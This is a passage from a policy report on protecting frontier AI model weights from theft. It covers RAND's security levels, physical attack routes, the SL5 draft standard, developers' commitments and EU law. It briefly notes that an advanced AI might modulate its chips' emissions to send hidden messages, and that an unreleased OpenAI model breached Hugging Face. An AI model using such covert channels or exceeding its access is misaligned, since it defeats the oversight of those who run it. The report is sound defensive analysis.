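| Over a slow link | 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |
| Over an office-grade link | 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| Over a fast data center link | 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
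| Onto a hard drive | 250 megabytes per second | 67 minutes | 33 minutes |

Stealing model weights takes minutes over a fast link, but over a slow one the thief has to go unnoticed for weeks or months. This is why RAND suggests limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold weights. One of its stricter examples caps a protected site's total output at 5 percent of the weights' size per year, or 50 gigabytes for a terabyte model. A site that sent a million users 1,000 tokens each per day, at about 4 bytes per token, would send out 4 gigabytes a day and reach the yearly cap in less than two weeks.

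That helps explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. In a looser example, up to 50 researchers can each take out 1 gigabyte of output a month. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, more than a whole compressed copy of the weights, so this limit depends on honest users keeping control of most of the accounts.

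Output limits also do little to protect the key that decrypts the weights. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so even a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would let it out in under a second. A thief who stole an encrypted drive could get the key separately, perhaps through the faint signals that equipment gives off.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The report defines five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), which describe how much an attacker can do, and a matching Security Level (SL1 to SL5) for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions in full.

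| Attacker | People and time | Budget up to | Example | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal group or industrial spies | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 experienced specialists, a year | $10 million | Foreign intelligence agency | SL4 |
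| OC5 | 1,000 leading specialists, several years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | SL5 |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as senior researchers, who may have little money but already have access. RAND puts them alongside criminal groups because defending against each requires a similar investment.

The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a leading AI developer could plausibly be the target of one. They run only a handful of OC5 operations. Even SL5 doesn't guarantee complete protection, since RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

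This is still the common vocabulary for discussing the security of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic techniques, and the think tank IFP proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

### Seven physical routes

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. It found evidence that most of them have been used in the real world. Seven of the 38 involve unauthorized physical access.

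| Physical route | A related case |
|---|---|
| Reaching sensitive machines directly | Attackers posing as janitors planted devices that recorded keystrokes at a London bank |
| Leaving a harmful device for staff to find | A USB device found in a parking lot on a military base infected US Defense Department computers in 2008 |
| Reaching staff devices away from the site | US border officers pressured a NASA laboratory employee into letting them search a work phone |
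| Evading electronic locks and cameras | Researchers found a flaw that let them copy hotel master keys |
| Defeating a device's physical protections | Researchers extracted encryption keys from computer memory |
| Breaking in with weapons or force | Robbers incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data center and stole servers |
| Taking over the site with soldiers | Myanmar's military sent armed soldiers into data centers on the day of its 2021 coup |

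These cases show that the routes exist, but because none involved model weights, they don't show how likely a thief would be to use those routes to steal weights. The Chicago break-in was the site's fourth in two years, which suggests that the operator had not fixed its security weaknesses.

A building's security also affects other categories of attack. An intelligence service might bribe a technician, tamper with equipment before delivery, or pick up signals from a neighboring room. The experts disagreed more about how feasible such attacks were than about how feasible ordinary hacking was, and more about what states could do than about what amateurs and criminals could do. Much of the evidence on states' methods is secret.

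### Physical measures from SL1 to SL5

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Main physical measures |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Keep weights mainly in a standard cloud provider's data centers, which have guards and other security |
| SL2 | Guard the data center, admit only authorized people, and restrict and log visitors |
| SL3 | Put at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines. Search often for intruders and routinely for unauthorized devices. Test physical security by trying to get in |
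| SL4 | Guard every route with both people and electronic systems, so that no one or two people can get in without further approval. Log every entry on paper and electronically. Ban phones, laptops and other digital devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Post multiple armed guards at all times. Let nobody work on the system alone. Inspect all devices frequently for signs of tampering |

According to RAND, a standard cloud provider's data centers satisfy the physical requirements of SL2. At SL3, the developer or a high-end security firm has to run the physical security instead of the building's owner. The machines that hold weights also can't be shared with other organizations, though machines in a public cloud often are.

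SL4 requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service couldn't meet the level's rules on isolating weights, although a more specialized service might. SL4 also requires confidential computing that withstands physical attacks, which the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not. At SL5, protection has to match what the US government requires for some of its most highly classified information. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* outlines purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models, and the 2026 draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues sets out more detailed requirements for the level.

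The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to hold even if all the others have failed. A fence, a door and a rack lock may therefore not count as three layers, because a single stolen badge might open both the door and the lock.

Like SOC 2 and FedRAMP, the physical measures for SL1 to SL4 don't specify how long barriers must delay an intruder or how quickly guards must respond. The physical tests required from SL3 upward could reveal a slow response, but only if the testers time the guards.

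RAND presents these lists as benchmarks, not a formal standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Where the leading developers stand

IAPS consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concluded that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states. It also concluded that private companies tend to underinvest in security because others bear some of the harm from a breach. These are informed judgments about the industry as a whole, and the study doesn't rate individual companies. It is most useful for identifying neglected problems, such as emissions from AI chips and tampering with hardware before installation. It also noted that there was no security standard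 specifically for AI data centers.

Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, published in TIME in April 2025, covers a report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. According to the article, Gladstone spent a year on the research and visited one major technology company's data center with former US special forces personnel. Security officials and data center operators told the firm about an attack on an AI data center in which someone stole intellectual property, but they didn't identify the stolen material as model weights. They also described an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year.

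The site visit makes this report unusually relevant to physical security, but one visit can't show that every AI data center is vulnerable. The public version also omits important details, so outsiders can't check the most alarming claims. The report cites a former OpenAI researcher who described two security weaknesses there. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3 on RAND's scale, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-led a task force of about 40 people working to make SL5 possible and had talked with the companies, but called this a personal estimate because the labs' actual levels were not public.

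The Financial Times reported the newest estimate on December 4, 2026: security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither had fully reached SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating but relies on the Financial Times report, so it is not independent evidence.

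Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, since outsiders could miss defenses that the company keeps private. But according to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states using newly discovered software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard. This admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings because Anthropic knows its own systems and has little reason to understate its security.

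Another 2026 assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. The published estimates have therefore changed little since Thiergart's talk, although the models have become much more capable. These estimates cover a company's overall security. A developer with strong physical security could still rate poorly because of weak passwords, so an SL3 rating doesn't show how well a particular building would keep out an intruder.

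### Would a thief bother with the building?

A weight thief would probably use a network, a stolen password or an insider rather than a physical attack. RAND acknowledges that physical attacks often carry a higher risk of getting caught and heavier penalties. Of more than 20,000 data breaches reported in the United States, almost 12 percent involved some physical element. Most were not thefts by spies, and the definition of "physical" may differ from RAND's, but the figure suggests that attackers usually find it easier to avoid physical attacks.

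Two recent incidents at AI companies required no physical intrusion. In July 2026, the cybersecurity startup Hacktron got into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes what appears to be the same break-in as part of a bug-hunting program. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights. IFP warns that AI may also make hacking easier for attackers with few resources.

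A thief can choose the easiest route, and better network security changes which route that is. Suppose a state has a 20 percent chance of stealing the weights over a network, a 10 percent chance through an insider and a 5 percent chance by getting into the building. Improving the building's security would barely matter while the state can use the network. If the developer then cuts the network and insider risks to 2 percent each, the state's best chance is 5 percent, through the building, and further spending on network security would not lower it.

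Limits on output have the same effect. A thief facing a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would need centuries to send out a terabyte, but only about an hour to copy it onto a hard drive. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. It also notes that if a site is easy to enter, a capable adversary could anonymously hire local criminals at almost no risk to itself. Lower risk, the usual reason for preferring a remote attack, would then be a much weaker reason.

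Physical access can also be one step in a network attack. Even if the data is encrypted, someone who enters a building once might leave a device behind and collect information later, when an authorized employee uses the system.

For a developer that hasn't fully reached SL3, better account security and insider controls are probably the most urgent improvements. But buildings take longer to change. IAPS notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to add during design than to retrofit. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, told Perrigo that dozens of sites could become stranded assets because their owners can't upgrade them to the required security level. A developer that expects to need SL4 or SL5 protection within a few years would have to settle the building's requirements before construction starts, even if hackers are the bigger threat today.

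## What the SL5 draft and other new standards require of a building

The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is the fullest public description of a building meant to keep model weights from a leading state. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together frontier AI labs, data center companies and government security specialists. The draft is version 0.1, which they expect to refine significantly, and no later version appears to be public.

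The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force wants US labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. Construction takes longer than that, so a developer would have to put up the building before knowing whether it would need one.

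The draft is an overlay, a document that adjusts the controls in an existing catalog, in this case NIST SP 800-53. Later versions will also build on the Defense Department's rules for Impact Level 6. The current text mentions neither vehicle barriers nor armed guards. An operator can add those fairly late, so the omission probably reflects the draft's narrow scope, not a judgment that they are unnecessary.

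### The assumed attacker

The draft assumes a state attacker at OC5, the strongest level on RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The state may also have spent decades developing its access, so it could have a source at a supplier before construction begins.

Thiergart and colleagues expect the draft's main user to be a lab close to fully automating its AI research. A rival state might want to steal that lab's research as well as its weights, or sabotage its work, and the draft covers these threats too. It counts misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures aimed specifically at them to later versions.

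### Red Zones, Black Zones and weight enclaves

A Red Zone is a hardened area for machines that store or process protected information, or can reach it over the network. A Black Zone has no network path to that information. The two may share a building, so the reception desk could be in a Black Zone next to a data hall in a Red Zone.

Machines that work directly with weights belong in a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that runs only tested and signed code. Neither the enclaves nor the wider SL5 network may connect to outside networks, and hardware restricts how much data can leave an enclave.

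The SL5 draft requires each enclave to fit in one facility and prohibits direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Anything above the data limit must travel on encrypted drives. The draft gives a speculative example in which several sites train a model together and synchronize once a day by shipping these drives. With two sites, each would send 365 deliveries a year, for which the draft requires only "appropriate physical safeguards".

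Researchers' desks must also be in a Red Zone if their computers connect to the SL5 network. The draft allows remote offices, in San Francisco for example, but they must meet the same building rules as the data center. Thiergart warned in 2025 that frontier engineers wouldn't want to move to a data center in the desert. Remote offices solve that problem but give the operator more buildings to harden and guard.

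### ICD 705 construction

Red Zones follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's construction rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs).

The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, so that nobody can crawl in under a raised floor or over a false ceiling. Openings for air, power and fire suppression must not leave a gap. This is probably harder in a data hall than in an office, because a hall full of AI chips needs much more power and cooling.

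Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must be shielded against radio and light signals.

Soundproofing stops people outside from overhearing conversations, so it protects research ideas much more than weights. The draft lets an operator choose which parts of ICD 705 to apply, depending on whether it wants to prevent only theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, theft of research and threats from AI systems themselves. A site that only runs finished models might therefore need less soundproofing than a research office.

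The draft also requires cables that carry an enclave's traffic out of a Red Zone to run through a protected distribution system, which uses hardened pipes and alarms to prevent tapping. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. The draft's summary limits the requirement to "nearby connections", but the detailed rule does not, so it is unclear what would apply to a researcher who queries a model from another city.

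### TEMPEST and shielded racks

TEMPEST is the US government's name for measures against spying on the signals that equipment unintentionally emits. Working chips give off faint radio waves and use different amounts of power depending on the calculation. A spy who records either signal could work out some of the data. The short key that decrypts the weights is at more risk than the weights themselves.

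Red Zones therefore need radio shielding around the whole space, as well as equipment that smooths out telltale changes in power use. The draft also bans wireless devices and cameras and microphones for video calls. It does not specify whether operators may still film their racks with security cameras.

Machines that process protected models in a weight enclave need a second shield around the rack. It must weaken signals by 100 decibels (dB) at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The fraction of a signal's power that gets through a shield rated at A decibels is

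fraction = 10^(−A/10)

A 100 dB shield lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. The SL5 draft leaves open whether racks need that much shielding. A 60 dB shield would let through one millionth of the power, or 10,000 times as much. In open space a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a spy could pick up the same signal from 100 times as far away. The choice could therefore affect how much land around the hall an operator has to control.

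The rack shields also separate enclaves in the same building from one another. Another reason for the shields, according to Thiergart and colleagues, is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send hidden messages.

Few commercial operators are likely to have experience with such shielding. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviews widely used standards and finds that, outside classified settings, they rarely recommend enough protection against emissions. Like the SL5 draft, it favors overlays on existing standards such as SP 800-53.

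### The three physical controls it adds to SP 800-53

ICD 705 supplies most of the draft's building rules, but three come from enhancements in NIST's PE family that FedRAMP leaves out.

| Enhancement | What NIST's catalog asks for | What the SL5 draft specifies |
|---|---|---|
| PE-2(3) | Let only people with suitable clearance, authorization or need enter without an escort | Only people with the highest private clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times |
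| PE-3(8) | Install access control vestibules at locations the organization chooses | Vestibules at every Red Zone entry and exit, with multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect tailgating |
| PE-19(1) | Follow national policies on emissions | Radio shielding and power conditioning for Red Zones |

The vestibules are there to prevent tailgating and badge sharing, while the two-person rule is for insiders.

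"At all times" presumably means whenever anyone is inside, because the draft also calls for motion detectors, which would be little use in a room that is never empty. Even so, a hall staffed around the clock would need 336 hours of cleared staff time a week, or more than eight full-time employees, not counting cover for vacations.

SenL-5, the highest of five levels in a private clearance system, is meant for the custodians of the weights. They fill in a disclosure form modeled on the government's security clearance form, are interviewed, and name references whom the company also interviews. The company monitors their work closely and screens them again every 13 months.

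Everyone else, including people cleared one level lower, needs a continuous escort with SenL-5 clearance, and the operator must log what the escorted person does. This rule suits a data hall but not a remote office. The office is also a Red Zone, so read literally, the rule would require an ordinary researcher there to have a weight custodian's clearance or spend the working day with an escort. A later version could fix this by setting a lower clearance for offices where nobody can reach the weights directly.

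### The alarm response limits

Red Zones need sensors on every way in and motion detectors inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if staff have locked it in a government-approved container. A running server can't be locked in such a container, so the 5-minute limit presumably applies to data halls and the 15-minute limit to items such as spare drives.

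In the example building, guards who met the 5-minute limit would still arrive 2 minutes late if the first alarm came at the data hall door. The operator would have to add more than 2 minutes of delay inside the hall or detect the intruder sooner. The draft doesn't specify how long a wall, door or rack must hold, but it encourages early detection through layers such as fences and controlled areas around the Red Zone.

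### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The answer could determine whether existing data centers are usable. If a separate rack is enough, an operator could put an enclave in a hall that already meets the Red Zone rules. If the weights need their own building, a developer has to plan for it before construction. How far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression is also unsettled. Sharing is cheaper, but one act of sabotage could then shut down several zones.

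It is also unclear who should certify the building. The SL5 draft assigns this to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, but leaves open whether that provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. On this point the draft is weaker than SOC 2, which brings in an outside firm.

Private vetting may be the hardest problem. A company can use only the sources the law allows, and the SL5 draft acknowledges that developers may need the government's help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. The draft also has no settled standard for screening people who aren't US citizens, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring.

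Ordinary government clearances might not work either. Thiergart argued in 2025 that the process is too slow for AI companies and that many of their technical staff, including some who would be hard to replace, are not US citizens. Strict compartments, which let people see only what their task requires, would also slow research.

The two-person rule makes up for some of the weakness in vetting, but not all of it. Suppose a site has 50 cleared employees, two of whom secretly work for the same state, and it picks a random pair for each of three daily shifts. There are 1,225 possible pairs and 1,095 shifts in a year, so the chance that the two spies work at least one shift together is

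P(paired at least once) = 1 − (1 − 1/1,225)¹⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 0.59

The site would need better vetting, more people on each shift or machines that resist tampering even by the staff.

Such machines may not be ready in time. *FIPS 140-3*, the US standard for hardware that protects encryption keys, was not written with states explicitly in mind, according to *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026. The agenda cites leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against state attackers will take 18 months to 4 years to develop. Counting from the agenda's publication, it would be ready between January 2028 and July 2030, while the Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

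### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, but concluded in its August 2026 report on secure inference data centers that operators could now build an SL5 facility with proven technology. The facility would have to do much less than an ordinary data center, running finished models but not training new ones.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. A request could enter through one diode and the answer leave through another, so an attacker who got a malicious request in could not pull data back along the same path. A thief might still try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers, so RAND also relies on formally verified protocols, rules for exchanging data that engineers have mathematically proved to have certain properties.

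*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) lists five design decisions for a data center that has to withstand attacks by a state. Comer works at RAND, and their slides appear to describe the same project. The table gives each decision's likely benefits and drawbacks.

| Decision | Likely security benefit | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| Service that tolerates delays and interruptions | Staff can shut the site down when something looks wrong | Immediate answers at any hour |
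| Fixed software and no networking | Fewer ways in for hackers, and no malicious updates | New features and live connections |
| Custom equipment for one purpose | Fewer functions for an attacker to misuse | Cheaper, more flexible standard equipment |
| Restrictions on what may enter the building | Fewer chances to bring in altered parts or hidden devices | Quick upgrades and repairs |
| As few people on site as possible | Fewer insiders who can touch a machine | Routine hands-on maintenance |

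The SL5 draft addresses the vetting problem with pairs of cleared staff. Another approach is to keep people out, which might be practical if the operator leaves broken machines in place. If 5 percent of servers failed each year and nobody repaired them, about 90 percent would still work after two years (0.95² ≈ 0.90), by which time the model might be out of date.

Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside", which is discouraging for operators who hope to upgrade existing halls. Their slides don't include the evidence for this conclusion.

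RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company with a popular chatbot could not serve its customers from such a site, so it would still keep copies of its weights in less secure buildings unless it reserved its most sensitive models for the secure site.

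The design is consistent with Nevo's view in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan can both fully use frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a government feasibility study, followed by small pilot sites that run models but don't do the main stage of training. The final step would be full-scale SL5 data centers, owned by the government and costing tens of billions of dollars.

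### NIST's draft and its missing companion

The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. In July 2026 NIST published a draft, SP 800-239, that covers part of this subject. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, identifies the main threats and suggests possible solutions.

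The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning the machines, networks, storage and software that handle AI work. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a "correlative initiative". They also use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment, so a company could follow all of NIST's AI data center guidance without having a fence around its site.

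The public comment period closed on September 25. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says the recommendations might eventually influence what federal agencies require from suppliers. If the companion guidance takes longer, agencies could have detailed expectations for the machines but none for the building that houses them.

It isn't clear how far the companion initiative has progressed. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced an online workshop on July 22 and 23, on topics including construction, physical security and personnel. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists a talk called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" by Tomlinson, who works at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also chaired the session on construction and physical security. The framework could well be the companion initiative, but the agenda doesn't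 confirm this, and no draft appears to be public.

### RAND's SL3 standard and AI705

Two other projects on the workshop agenda could matter for buildings. The first is an SL3 standard, which Jair Aguirre of RAND presented. It could give auditors more precise requirements to test against than RAND's 2024 benchmarks. It might also be useful sooner than an SL5 standard, since the leading developers appear to be around SL3.

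Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force presented AI705, an overlay on ICD 705 for secure work areas and protection against emissions at frontier AI data centers. The March draft suggested that SL5 might need an updated ICD 705 and more rules for AI sites, and AI705 looks like an attempt to write them. It may answer some of the draft's open questions about shielding. Neither AI705 nor the SL3 standard appears to have a public text yet, so a developer planning a building can't rely on either.

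### ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms

ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, has also published the specification TS 104 033. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) describes it as a security baseline for the platforms on which companies train and run AI models. These platforms consist of computing power, storage, networks and software, but not the buildings that house them.

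Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* lists requirements that include user access control, encryption, secure startup, logging and recovery after an attack. None concerns fences, doors or guards. The closest to physical protection is hardware-bound decryption, which lets only particular hardware decrypt a model and so helps if someone steals a drive.

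## What AI developers have promised and what the law asks

Until the SL5 draft and similar standards are finished, protection for buildings that hold model weights depends mostly on what developers have promised and what the law requires. The promises mainly cover accounts, networks and software. Anthropic, which publishes the most detail, added goals for the physical security of data centers only in October 2026.

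### Anthropic's commitments

Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its most capable models with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Version 3.4 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to maintain or improve these safeguards.

The security half of ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", who have access to the systems that process weights or can request it. Anthropic narrowed its promise in the month it put ASL-3 into effect. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded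 only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

Anthropic considered six kinds of attack for ASL-3, including physical attacks, but its physical examples involve people and offices. In them, someone breaks in to steal a device or plant a bug, or coerces an employee. The physical controls it lists are office security, monitoring, guest management and secure destruction of storage media. In October 2024 it had also published non-binding plans to sweep its premises for intruders and surveillance devices, and to test physical security with simulated attacks. It didn't specify whether those premises included data centers.

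A focus on offices made some sense while other companies ran the data centers. Anthropic is now building its own, and it gives this as a reason for adding the data center goals to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). These goals are part of a longer list of security improvements. The company aims to achieve "a strong majority" of that list by July 1, 2027, so it could meet its target without finishing all the physical work. The date is also rather late, since Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

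Anthropic has already put other work ahead of physical security once. *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project to simulate, on a very small scale, how the company would operate under extreme security, with isolated networks and equally strict physical controls. In October Anthropic reported that it had built the prototype but had mostly measured the loss of productivity and had not focused on the physical controls. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, which is a real advance on its view in May, when it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

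Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect AI that can automate research with security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. It doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone, because if more careful developers paused to improve their security, those with weaker protections would set the pace of development. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against hiring guards or hardening a data hall, which a company can do while it keeps developing models. The best reply is that a thief could steal a similar model from a less careful rival, so one company's spending would reduce the overall danger only a little.

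Anthropic has SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 audits, and outside auditors suggested important changes to the initial design of its ASL-3 controls. The company doesn't state whether any of the auditors inspected a data center that holds its weights. Its current policy also requires outside reviewers for some of its risk reports, but Anthropic chooses them for their expertise in testing models, which is little help in judging physical security.

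### The other five developers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets Californian and European law. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, monitors them continuously, and controls access with measures such as multi-person approval. The framework also mentions physical protection, and OpenAI cites ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2 as outside checks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to severe risks and can go further than the law requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, called for the company to name the attackers it expects to withstand and to publish the results of security tests. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it now has a chance to make both changes. The announcement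 came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links its protections to what a model can do. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes a stricter standard called "Security Level 2+" but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment and has limited accountability to outsiders. The standard's name suggests protection somewhat above RAND's SL2. Google has a practical advantage because it runs most of the data centers it uses and can instruct its own guards.

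*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Microsoft, Meta and xAI. The table uses the frameworks these three companies published in 2025.

| Developer | Attackers covered | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers, ordinary insiders and untargeted state programs | States that target it, and insiders with access to systems that process weights |
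| OpenAI | Describes network, device and personnel risks instead of types of attacker | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the model's capabilities | Depends on the model's capabilities |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | States, unless a model reaches the critical risk level |
| Meta | Hackers and thieves in general | None named, but for the riskiest models Meta promises only what is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
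| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | States, by implication |

The promises by Microsoft, Meta and xAI are broad enough to cover data centers but don't single them out. Microsoft comes closest to promising a physical measure, as it expects critical-risk models to need physical limits on how much data can flow between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world.

### Claude on other companies' machines

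A developer that rents machines can promise to protect its weights, but the supplier hires the guards and technicians. The developer therefore has to write the security it promised into its contract with the supplier, and a supplier that rents its building has to do the same with its landlord. These contracts are rarely public.

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented. It offers Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and requires partners that host them to have security controls equivalent to its own. Its published list of controls includes multi-factor authentication, audit logs, penetration testing, protection against insiders, and "logical separation" (keeping customers apart with software). The list doesn't include locks, cameras, guards or a separate room. Penetration testing could include an attempt to enter the building, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does.

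*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), an online post by a critic of the company, argued that this was not enough and that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. Claude is available in many cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of the cloud companies ordered a theft, that company's staff could reach the machines, alter the access logs and copy the weights from memory.

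Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied without exception in every cloud environment, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their own customers. Habryka also thought a theft unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

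The more important disagreement was over who counts as an insider. Suppose a cloud company's technician can open a server that runs Claude but has no permission to access the weights. Anthropic's policy excluded insiders with access to "systems that process model weights" from the attackers it promised to stop, so the promise would not cover this technician if suppliers' staff count as insiders. Habryka thought that only Anthropic's own staff were insiders, which would make the technician an outsider whom Anthropic had promised to stop. The second Anthropic employee counted suppliers' staff as insiders but thought the exclusion applied only to people authorized to access the weights, so Anthropic would still have promised to stop the technician.

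Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. The employee disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access. The employee also believed that Anthropic was well protected against partners' staff who had only physical access to the machines, but did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

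A cloud company has strong legal and commercial reasons not to rob a major customer, so Habryka's scenario is probably not the main danger. A more serious danger is that a foreign intelligence service recruits the technician, and that attack is outside ASL-3's scope under all three readings. The supplier's background checks and supervision may be the main defense against it, but Anthropic's published list doesn't specify how strict they must be.

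### Duties to disclose and duties to protect

The table shows whether each measure requires a developer to describe its security or to implement it.

| Measure | Main duty | Wording on physical security | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Protect | Covers the model's "physical infrastructure" | In force for these models since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Protect, for companies that sign | Restrict access to data centers and inspect them | Voluntary |
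| California's SB 53 | Disclose, and keep published promises | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclose, and keep published promises | None in the amended law | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Protect, as a condition of some exports | Security standards for approved data centers | Abandoned in May 2025 |

### The European Union

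Article 55 of the EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to protect weights. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for these models and their physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", though its introductory text mentions physical access controls as one way to provide this protection. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

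Developers can use the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the law. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must decide which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. To protect unreleased weights, the company should limit access to data centers and other sensitive workplaces to people who need to be there, and regularly inspect these sites for unauthorized people and devices. It should also keep a register of everywhere it stores the weights.

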